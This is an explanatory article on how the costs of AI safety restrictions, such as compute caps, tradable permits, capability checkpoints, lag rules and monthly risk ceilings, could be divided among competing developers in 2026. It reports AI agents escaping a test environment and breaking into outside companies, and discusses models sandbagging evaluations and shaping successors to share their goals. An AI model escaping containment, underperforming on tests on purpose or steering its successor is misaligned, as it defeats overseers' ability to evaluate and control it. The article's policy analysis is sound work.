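# Allocating shared costs of safety restrictions among competing AI developers

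## What a safety restriction costs an AI developer

When competing AI developers accept a common safety restriction, each gives something up, such as computing power it had planned to use, a product it had planned to sell, or part of its lead. Allocating these costs means deciding how much each developer gives up. The question arises whenever several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) agree or are ordered to limit some activity. States that share a river and oil producers that share a quota have argued over the same question for decades. In AI, it was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026.

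### Compute, and the price of slowing alone

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, often counted in chip-hours. It has three main uses. Capability research covers the training runs and experiments that make models more capable. Safety research examines whether models behave as their developers intend, and how to stop them when they don't. External inference means running finished models for customers, which brings in revenue.

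These uses overlap. *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work. Those agents run on inference, the same operation that serves paying customers, but their purpose is research. The article also reports that Anthropic recently directed about 6% of its research and development compute to safety work, a rare figure on how a developer splits its compute. If Anthropic doubled that share to 12% while the total stayed fixed, the share left for its other research and development would fall from 94% to 88%, a cut of about 6.4% in the compute for that work.

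A developer loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its competitors. Suppose developer A is eight weeks ahead of developer B. If A alone holds back its next model for six weeks, its lead falls to two weeks. If B also waits six weeks, the lead stays at eight. A loses six weeks of sales from the new model either way, but if it waits alone, it also loses most of its lead, and customers and recruits tend to go to the developer with the better model.

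Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the problem in the terms of a standard puzzle in game theory: both players would do better if both held back, yet each does best by pressing on, whatever the other does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the hopeful conclusion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". (Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it.)

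That holds only among the companies that slow down. In the example, C has not agreed to slow down. After the joint delay, it trails A by fourteen weeks instead of twenty, and B by six instead of twelve. Although A and B waited equally long, B lost half its lead over C, while A lost less than a third.

### The four costs

The most visible loss is compute that a developer may not use as planned. The developer keeps paying for chips it has bought or rented, whatever it runs on them, so its loss is the difference in value between the planned use and the best use still allowed. If a limit moves *h* chip-hours out of a training run where each was worth *v* to the developer, and the best remaining use is worth *w* per chip-hour, the loss is *h* × (*v* − *w*). This may be small if the chips can switch to serving customers, but if they are idle, *w* is zero and the developer loses the full *v* for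 each chip-hour.

Outsiders can estimate a ceiling for *h* from the size of a data centre and a rough value for *w* from market prices. But *v* is private information because it depends on what the developer expects from the next training run, and the developer's own staff may be guessing. The exact value of *h* is also hard to determine without access to the building. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

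Safety restrictions can also delay products or keep them off the market. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, before the end of July, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended for weeks and the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed. In the autumn, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by six weeks and paused releases, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

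Release dates are public, so anyone can count how many weeks late a model is. Lost revenue is harder to measure, because some customers buy later while others go elsewhere for good, and outsiders cannot see the company's sales forecast from before the delay. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the model was otherwise ready for release. Training runs fall behind schedule for ordinary engineering reasons, and a developer that gets credit for restraint has a motive to attribute any delay to safety.

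Spending on safety work and audits is the easiest of the four costs to measure because it is invoiced. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* puts Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture, which is to act as an outside evaluator, at $1 billion over five years, or an average of $200 million a year. The magazine complains that burdens on this scale suit large, established companies and strangle new ones. The arithmetic supports this in part, since an audit bill that does not shrink with company size takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

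Giving evaluators access can also expose a developer's trade secrets, a cost that isn't included in the invoice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but haven't given them the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. Only the developers can estimate how much a leak would cost them, and even their estimates would be poor.

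Some safety spending may also pay for itself. Mowshowitz argues in an earlier piece, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that all the big developers underinvest in safety so badly that shifting resources into it would serve their own interests and increase their sales. If he is right, a scheme that credits every dollar of safety spending would partly reward companies for spending that already benefited them.

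The last cost is lost position against rivals outside the agreement, which is C's gain in the example above. Estimates of this cost differ the most because it depends on how close those rivals are and how much being first is worth. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, even a small loss of position could outweigh the other three costs together. By contrast, Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. Benchmark scores and release dates give some evidence of the gap, but no public data series measures the value of a week's lead, and each developer has its own private estimate.

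In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He is claiming the second and fourth costs, the two that outsiders are least able to check. The claim may well be true. Mowshowitz accepts it in part, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. But private figures become a problem when a rule for sharing a cut depends on them, because a developer that can expect a smaller cut by reporting a larger loss will tend to do so.

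### What a sharing scheme has to settle

Any scheme for dividing a restriction has to answer five questions.

1. What does the limit apply to? It could be chip-hours, the size of a single training run, a score on a capability test or the date of a release. The choice largely decides which cost dominates. A limit on training compute falls on research, while a limit on releases falls on sales.
2. What is the baseline, the past or present quantity from which each cut is measured? Take a 10% cut from last year's use. A developer that used 100 units last year and uses 100 now comes down to 90. One that used 100 last year and has since doubled to 200 must also come down to 90, which is a cut of 55% from where it stands.
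3. Which rule divides the cut? Let two developers with baselines of 100 and 50 shed 30 units between them. A proportional cut takes 20 from the larger and 10 from the smaller. Equal cuts take 15 from each. A priority rule serves the senior claim in full before the junior claim receives anything, so the junior party may lose all 30.
4. What is the trigger, the measured condition that brings the cut into force or lifts it? An incident could serve, or a test result, or a date.
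5. What happens to a party that exceeds its share? It might pay a fine, take a deeper cut next time, lose its licence or suffer nothing worse than bad press.

Negotiators can leave any of these terms out of the agreement, but the missing terms will be settled by default once the cut begins. If no baseline is agreed, each developer will measure its cut from the year that suits it, and developers that don't comply will face no penalty unless the agreement sets one.

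The fifth question is whether a share is a voluntary commitment, which its maker can change or abandon without legal penalty, or a legal entitlement, which its holder can defend before a court or regulator.

Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. An evaluator can report that a developer has trained past its share, but unless someone has the power to act on the report, the developer's rivals gain little more than the information.

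### How the question became practical in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Soon afterwards, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

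A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement's site lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They are asking for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for a pause.

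OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind, and notes the conspicuous absence of Elon Musk's xAI. The fourth cost concerns a developer of that size remaining outside an agreement.

The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety then called on the companies to work together, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September. They described coordinated pacing as likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

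Amodei's essay followed the same month. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face agents would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express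 adds that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that rivals can lawfully agree on such limits.

The heads of rival companies responded within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply fully endorses the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon qualified his reply, adding that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

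Trump refused, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Amodei, the White House accord later in September did advocate steps similar to his first one.

The July letter answers none of the five questions. Its signatories name a target, "automated AI development", but no measurable quantity. OpenAI's endorsement suggests a trigger, the point at which acceleration becomes "so high that the world will need to pace", but gives no number.

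Amodei's three steps are most developed on checking compliance. He proposes limiting the rate of progress, which is not a unit like the chip-hour, and reportedly concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". His trigger is a standard that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He is clearer about parties that refuse to join, calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also reaches the unwilling.

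The steps contain no baseline and no rule for dividing a cut, and the allies already disagree widely about the baseline. If research slows, as Amodei wants, the developer with the most ambitious training plans would lose most. If research continues and companies only delay releases, as Musk suggested, the heaviest loss would fall on the developer that depends most on selling its newest model.

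## Proposals for dividing a limit on compute

Other writers have proposed the figures that Amodei's plan lacks, and most would limit compute because outsiders can count it. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can check now or soon, and adds that few companies have frontier-scale computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers from more than twenty institutions, points out that governments may refuse to sign an agreement that nobody can check. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are also "fairly easy to game".

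Two hypothetical developers can be used to compare the proposals. Developer L has 1,000 units of compute and uses 640 of them for capability research. Developer S has 200 units and uses 160 for capability research. Suppose a limit cuts their combined capability research from 800 units to 180. Each proposal either divides the 180 units differently between L and S or changes the total.

### A cap on each developer's research share

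Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published the most detailed design, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish audited figures on how they use their compute, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Developers would then move compute out of capability research until that research uses no more than a set share of their total, 15% in the main case.

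The disclosures start from a log that each developer keeps of every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also points to the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed and, for customers' requests, whether the output feeds into later training.

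The developer then converts all chip-hours into a common unit, since a new chip performs more computation in an hour than an old one. Larsen and Dean suggest the H100-equivalent, which expresses every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count any job that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The category covers experimenting with algorithms and data, preparing training data, training stronger models and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Idle chips go on a separate line.

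The developer publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. The website version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), says the report should also include the chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen want developers to report through a channel that punishes false reporting. They would start with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real liability.

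In one example of a developer that isn't pacing, capability research takes 64% of compute. Another 2% serves customers but also counts toward the capability share because the developer later trains on the material it produces, bringing the total to 66%. Pacing lowers that share to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that watch for misuse and 7 to research that doesn't advance capabilities. The 20% share is a milder restriction than the 15% cap in the main case.

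A 15% cap leaves L with 150 units of capability research and S with 30, for a total of 180. L gives up more units (490 against 130), but S loses a larger share of its research (about 81% against 77%) because it had spent a larger share of its compute on research (80% against 64%). In general, a developer that spends a share *r* of its compute on capability research loses a fraction 1 − *c*/*r* of that research under a cap of *c*. The rule is therefore hardest on a young company that has few customers and uses nearly all its chips to train models.

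A limit on research compute is easiest on a company that earns its money from inference or wants to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht mentions the cynical reading that Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at producing breakthroughs.

A developer can also raise its allowance by buying chips. If L buys another 200 units, its allowance rises from 150 to 180. S still has 30, so the two now do 210 units of capability research between them. A regulator could bring the total back to 180 by lowering the cap to about 12.9%, but L would then get 154 units and S only 26, so L's purchase would reduce S's allowance by four units. L couldn't easily return to its old level of research by buying chips, however. It would need about 4,270 units in all, more than four times its present fleet, and would have to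 find a permitted use for 85% of them.

The size of a developer's fleet can be disputed. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so any count has to be based on the compute a developer procures and controls. Some cases are still unclear, such as the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products. Epoch AI estimates that its treatment of such cases may change its figures by around 10% to 25%. Under a share-of-fleet cap, a developer would want to count a partner's customer-serving chips in its total. If S could claim 50 such units, its research allowance would rise from 30 to 37.5 even if it added no chips.

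A developer could also exploit the conversion ratios. Suppose L does its capability research on chips that the official ratio undervalues by 20%, and everything else on chips with an accurate ratio. It could then use about 181 units for capability research while truthfully reporting 15%.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that an auditor would have to establish that the compute they can see is doing what the developer claims, and that the developer has no other compute hidden from them. Lifland, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks nearly every pacing proposal depends on establishing both, even one that never mentions compute, because a developer could use hidden chips to break almost any rule. He rates his confidence in these arguments as medium.

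Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't work against a developer determined to cheat. They think auditors could use extra measures to keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of a developer's total compute, L could hide 60 units, twice S's allowance. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on outside compute and capability work labeled as something else, because a developer can drift into either without lying outright.

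Larsen and Dean published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would provide an extra year. They think that is most likely too little time unless governments use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

### Telling capability research from safety research

The cap works only if auditors can tell what a computing job is for, and often even the researchers running it can't be certain. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

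Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as developers can't make large capability gains with compute they have labelled as something else. This condition is demanding, which explains why they count mixed work as capability work. Otherwise, L could relabel 40 units of research and gain more than S's entire allowance.

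But the broad definition discourages safety work that also improves a developer's models, especially at the smaller developer. If S uses 20 units on such a project, that takes up two-thirds of its allowance of 30. L could run the same project with less than a seventh of its 150.

Inference is also hard to classify. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers for customers from inference used for training inside the company. An auditor needs to know where the output goes to tell them apart. A developer could let an outside firm generate training data through its public service and then buy the data back, and that inference would appear in the log as use by a paying customer.

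The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. Developers that passed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to inference, new applications or other safer work. Less research would fall under the limit, but the auditor would have to distinguish risky automated research from the ordinary kind, which may be even harder.

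### The all-inference pause and compute floors

In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal sets minimum shares of compute for the uses the group wants to encourage and leaves the rest for capability research. It assumes that the US government enforces the rules.

Their simplest option is a pause in which developers spend all their compute on external inference. They think the government could order one almost immediately, and they treat it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The pause would treat L and S alike in that both would stop capability research, but each would have to find customers for its whole fleet. S has only 40 units in other uses today, so its customer business would have to grow at least fivefold. L has 360, so its customer business would have to grow at least 2.8-fold. Both developers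 would be looking for customers at the same time, probably at falling prices, and any chip without a customer would have to stand idle.

A developer that expected the pause could generate training data in advance for use afterwards. Its staff could also keep making inference more efficient, since they can think about the problem without using the company's chips. The paper names these as the option's biggest weaknesses. An exception for safety research during the pause would have been desirable, according to the paper, but it would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. Leicht counts an all-inference order among the blunt measures that politicians will turn to if nobody has prepared anything better.

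The second option sets two floors, requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. L would have to use 700 units for customers and 250 for published safety research, leaving 50 for capability research. S would have to use 140 and 50, leaving 10. Under the paper's assumption that safety research would yield as much capability progress as another 5% of compute, L would in effect have 100 units for capability research and S 20. That is 10% of each developer's compute, which is still stricter than Larsen and Dean's 15% cap.

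The AI Futures Project treats 70% and 25% as examples. These two floors add up to 95% of a developer's chips, but in Larsen and Dean's illustration, 7% of the chips are idle because of faults, reserves and new machines that haven't started work, so the developer couldn't meet both floors. The rule would have to leave idle chips out of the total, which would give developers a reason to report as idle any chips they didn't want to count.

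The proposal addresses the classification problem by requiring developers to publish the research they do with their safety allocation. An auditor would only have to check whether a project had been published, not judge whether it counts as safety research. A developer could still use the allocation for capability research, but it would pay for all the compute and share the results with every competitor.

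Under this proposal, the floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers spent all of it on capabilities. Developers would publish their results and code, except for pre-approved items such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors to keep more of this work private, but the auditors would ensure that any capability progress was made public. Once the arrangement produced mostly safety progress, the floor could rise towards 25%. Developers could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

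The authors see a drawback in requiring companies to publish their safety experiments. A company may keep its best code out of them, and the results may then reveal little about its real systems. The authors see a serious alternative in keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much it would improve the company's own models.

Publication also moves value between developers. L would publish the results of 250 units of research and S the results of 50, and each could read the other's. S would get five times as much as it gave, which would partly make up for its tiny research allowance. Companies outside the agreement could read all of the research without contributing any. The authors are wary of the same problem between countries, and would rather the US not publish all its AI research unless other countries do the same.

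Developers could also get around the customer floor by buying back training data, so the AI Futures Project would have them agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce this, but the project would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Those auditors would also have to check who the customers are, since a developer short of demand could sell cheap inference to a friendly company.

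One argument for a compute-based slowdown is that it "would apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government couldn't use it to punish a company it dislikes. But companies subject to the same percentages would have different losses. A company with strong sales could easily meet a requirement to use at least 70% of its compute for customers, while one with few customers would pay for idle chips. A government that knew this could hurt the weaker seller by raising the minimum to 80%, while still appearing neutral.

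### Tradable permits under a total cap

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposes a system modeled on emissions trading. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would then obtain training permits, which they could buy and sell.

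The permits are risk-weighted. Independent evaluators assess each developer, and the result sets a multiplier *m*. A run that uses *C* units of compute requires *m* × *C* permits. For example, a run of 100 units would require 80 permits for a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, and 150 for a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5. Christoph wants safety work to lower a company's costs, so that the company has a financial reason to do it.

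The multipliers also affect how much compute developers can use in total. With 180 permits, they could use 225 units if every multiplier were 0.8, but only 120 if every multiplier were 1.5. To hold actual compute at 180 units, the regulator has to change the number of permits whenever the ratings change.

Who loses most depends on who initially receives the permits. Suppose L and S both have a multiplier of one, and trading always ends with L using 144 units and S using 36.

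- If the regulator gives each developer 90 permits, L has to buy 54 from S.
- If it gives L 144 and S 36, no money changes hands.
- If it auctions all 180, both developers pay the regulator, L for 144 permits and S for 36.

The chips do the same work in all three cases, but S sells in the first and buys in the last. Christoph mentions auctions and suggests spending the revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them. He gives no rule for dividing free permits between companies.

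He also does not specify how the freed compute should be used. Only high-stakes training runs need a permit, so a developer could use its other chips to serve customers, do safety work or run smaller experiments that improve its algorithms. Lifland warns that if a rule delays training runs but not this algorithmic research, unused improvements will accumulate and progress may come in a sudden burst once training resumes.

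Christoph admits that developers might split one large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run. He also concedes that "compute is not harm" and that governments might misuse the monitoring to watch private companies. He relies on random audits and rising penalties to make cheating more expensive than compliance. If an audit has a one-in-ten chance of catching a hidden run, the fine has to exceed ten times what the developer saves by hiding it.

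Trading could also let a rich developer buy permits it doesn't need in order to keep them from a rival. Multipliers could favour large companies too. If an evaluation costs L and S about the same and lowers both multipliers equally, L saves permits on far more units of compute.

### Flat ceilings and historical baselines

Treaty drafts for a global compute cap use a simpler rule, the same ceiling for everyone. The ceiling usually applies to the compute used to train a single system, because the aim is to prevent any system from becoming too powerful. A per-system ceiling doesn't divide a total between companies. If it were 90 units, L could train seven systems of that size with its present research compute, while S could train only one. Developers would have reason to argue about what counts as a single system.

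The ceiling can divide the 180 units only if it covers all of a developer's capability research in a given period. L and S would then get 90 units each, which would cut L's capability research by about 86% and S's by about 44%. The rule doesn't cover how the freed chips are used, so each developer would probably use them for whatever permitted work is most profitable.

Under a flat ceiling, a company gains compute by splitting in two. If L splits into two firms with 500 units each, each gets 90 and L's owners are back to 180. A regulator could hold the total at 180 by lowering the ceiling to 60 per firm, but L's halves would still have 120 between them and S would fall from 90 to 60. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat companies under common control as one developer, but common control is hard to determine in an industry with many joint ventures and cloud partnerships.

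None of these proposals uses a proportional cut from a historical baseline. Such a cut would reduce L's and S's capability research to 22.5% of their former levels, or 144 units for L and 36 for S.

| Rule for the 180 units | L keeps | S keeps | L loses | S loses | Ratio of L to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (800 units in use) | 640 | 160 | – | – | 4 to 1 |
| 15% of each fleet | 150 | 30 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 5 to 1 |
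| Proportional cut | 144 | 36 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 4 to 1 |
| Flat ceiling | 90 | 90 | 85.9% | 43.8% | 1 to 1 |

The ratio in the last column probably matters more than the difference in units. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the previous step needed. Developers that give up a large share of their compute therefore lose less capability than one might expect. By the same reasoning, a proportional cut roughly preserves L's lead over S, a share-of-fleet cap widens it a little, and a flat ceiling removes L's advantage in compute.

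The choice of rule also affects the relative position of rivals outside the agreement. A rival that uses 120 units for capability research would be using more than either L or S under the flat ceiling, but less than L under the other two rules.

Only Christoph's design directly addresses how to divide the limit between firms, using a market and risk multipliers, and it leaves the first allocation open. A flat ceiling on each developer would fix individual shares, but the treaty drafts set limits on AI systems rather than on developers. Larsen and Dean's cap and the AI Futures Project's pause and floors only imply a division. Both proposals set their percentages to slow research across the industry, and how much research each company can still do depends on the size of its computing fleet.

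A proportional cut makes the division explicit, but developers can compete to raise their baselines. If L learns of the cut in advance and raises its capability research from 640 units to 740 before the measuring period, its share of the 180 grows from 144 to 148 and S's falls to 32. A developer that cuts back before the measuring period loses part of its share. If S had voluntarily cut its capability research from 160 units to 120, it would get about 28 units instead of 36, and L would receive the other eight. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, ask that no policy systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers. Under the 15% share-of-fleet cap, S would keep its 30 units whether or not it had made that cut.

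## Proposals for dividing capability limits and the cost of safety work

Some proposals limit AI models instead of the chips they run on. They restrict how capable a model may become before its developer has to secure it, how soon researchers may use it to build its successor, or how much risk a company may create in a month. None contains a formula for dividing the cost. How much each company loses depends on how far ahead it is, how heavily its research relies on AI and how good its safeguards are.

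### Capability checkpoints

A capability checkpoint lets developers work freely until a model reaches a stated level, then requires them to meet a safety standard before going further. Amodei included one in the five principles for legislation he published in November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level without matching safety and security.

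The leader always reaches the checkpoint first. Take developers A and B again, with A eight weeks ahead and needing 12 weeks to meet the standard. A stops in week 0 and resumes in week 12. B arrives in week 8 and, if it also needs 12 weeks, resumes in week 20, still eight weeks behind A.

But B has had eight weeks' warning and may be able to copy what A did. If B needs only six weeks, it resumes in week 14 and A's lead shrinks to two weeks. Amodei wants companies to publish their safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Publishing lowers the industry's total cost, but under a checkpoint the company that publishes loses part of its lead.

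An older proposal spreads the wait more widely. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then pause related work too. In the example, A and B would both stop in week 0 and resume in week 12, leaving A's lead unchanged. B would lose 12 weeks because of a model it doesn't have, and might reasonably object to stopping eight weeks before its own model would reach the danger. A would answer that otherwise only the first company to find a danger loses time.

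A permanent ban would be even harder on the leader. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. If nobody may ever pass a certain level of capability, the followers keep improving until they reach it, and A's lead eventually falls to zero.

Any checkpoint needs a test of a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry now checks whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out advanced cyberattacks, or act dangerously on its own. The science is moving quickly, so a threshold fixed in law could soon be out of date. The AI Futures Project suggests using a broad score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adding some private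 tests to make cheating harder.

The leader also has the strongest motive to cheat. It could train a model to underperform on the tests, known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

### Lag rules for AI research

Under a lag rule, a developer may finish and sell a new model but must wait before using it to build the next one. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI systems may conduct or assist AI research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a shorter wait of about 60 to 90 days for models that bring a large jump in capability, and would let the regulator extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times. Mynavi News reports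 that Anthropic's staff may still use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once they have found it safe to run internally.

If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait means its researchers use the previous model for 14 days in every 90 and the newest one for the rest. With a 90-day wait they are always one model behind, and with a nine-month wait they are always three behind.

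The rule is hardest on the company whose research depends most on its newest model. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. A nine-month rule in August would have limited Anthropic to models it had finished by the previous November, before Claude led any noticeable share of the work. Anthropic might therefore have lost most of that 26%, although some of the rise may have come from better tools around the model, which the rule wouldn't take away. A competitor whose AI led 5% of its research would have had far less to lose.

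This gives the rule an unusual political advantage. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research can accept it with little sacrifice, since they would expect it to have little effect. The AI Futures Project also values the delay because a model that can't assist AI research can't sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Because of the wait, customers would get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project welcomes this, since society would see what the model can do before it is used for that research. But the wait could also help a rival outside the agreement. If C is a foreign company that can buy access to A's newest model, C may use it for AI research while A has to use one three generations older.

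Enforcement depends on how "AI research" and the end of training are defined. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. A company that keeps updating a model after launch would want to count from the first version and describe all later updates as maintenance.

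### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer the government to regulate danger directly by requiring each company to stay below a set level of assessed risk, such as a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that a company will create over a coming period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

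The 1% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It guesses that regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month. If the companies' risks are independent, 18 months at that rate give a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

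The AI Futures Project calls this threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The total risk it allows also grows with time. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk would create a total risk of about 60%. A regulator that wanted to hold the total at 40% would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the period grew.

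The example does not address how to divide the limit when another company enters. A fourth company with its own 1% a month would push the 18-month total above one half. To prevent that, the regulator could keep the industry limit at 3% a month and cut each company's share to 0.75%, but the three established developers would then have to become safer because a fourth had arrived. It could also make the newcomer buy a share or wait for one, which would protect the incumbents.

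Under a given risk ceiling, the company with the best safeguards gives up the least. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a month, and A's and B's models would each create a 4% monthly risk without safeguards. A's safeguards remove four-fifths of that risk, leaving 0.8%, so A can continue. B's remove half, leaving 2%, so B has to halve its remaining risk or slow down. A has already paid for its safeguards, but they count toward meeting the ceiling, whereas they would not count under a flat limit on compute.

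Companies would also have a reason to choose safer methods that cost more. They could avoid AI designs whose reasoning people can't follow, or pay for constant monitoring. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor with itself, it could withdraw that model and fix the problem, whereas a general slowdown would leave the model in use.

All of this depends on assessors being able to quantify risk. A report by the evaluation organisation METR on risks at frontier companies contains no quantitative estimates of the kind the ceiling requires. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could press for higher ones against a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project admits that it would be hard to prove such a judgement biased. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He adds that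 Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law alongside the one it treats as real.

If companies came to trust the assessments, they could agree on a ceiling without waiting for a government and lower it together in small steps. The AI Futures Project concedes that one defection could send them all back to racing.

### Protecting cautious developers

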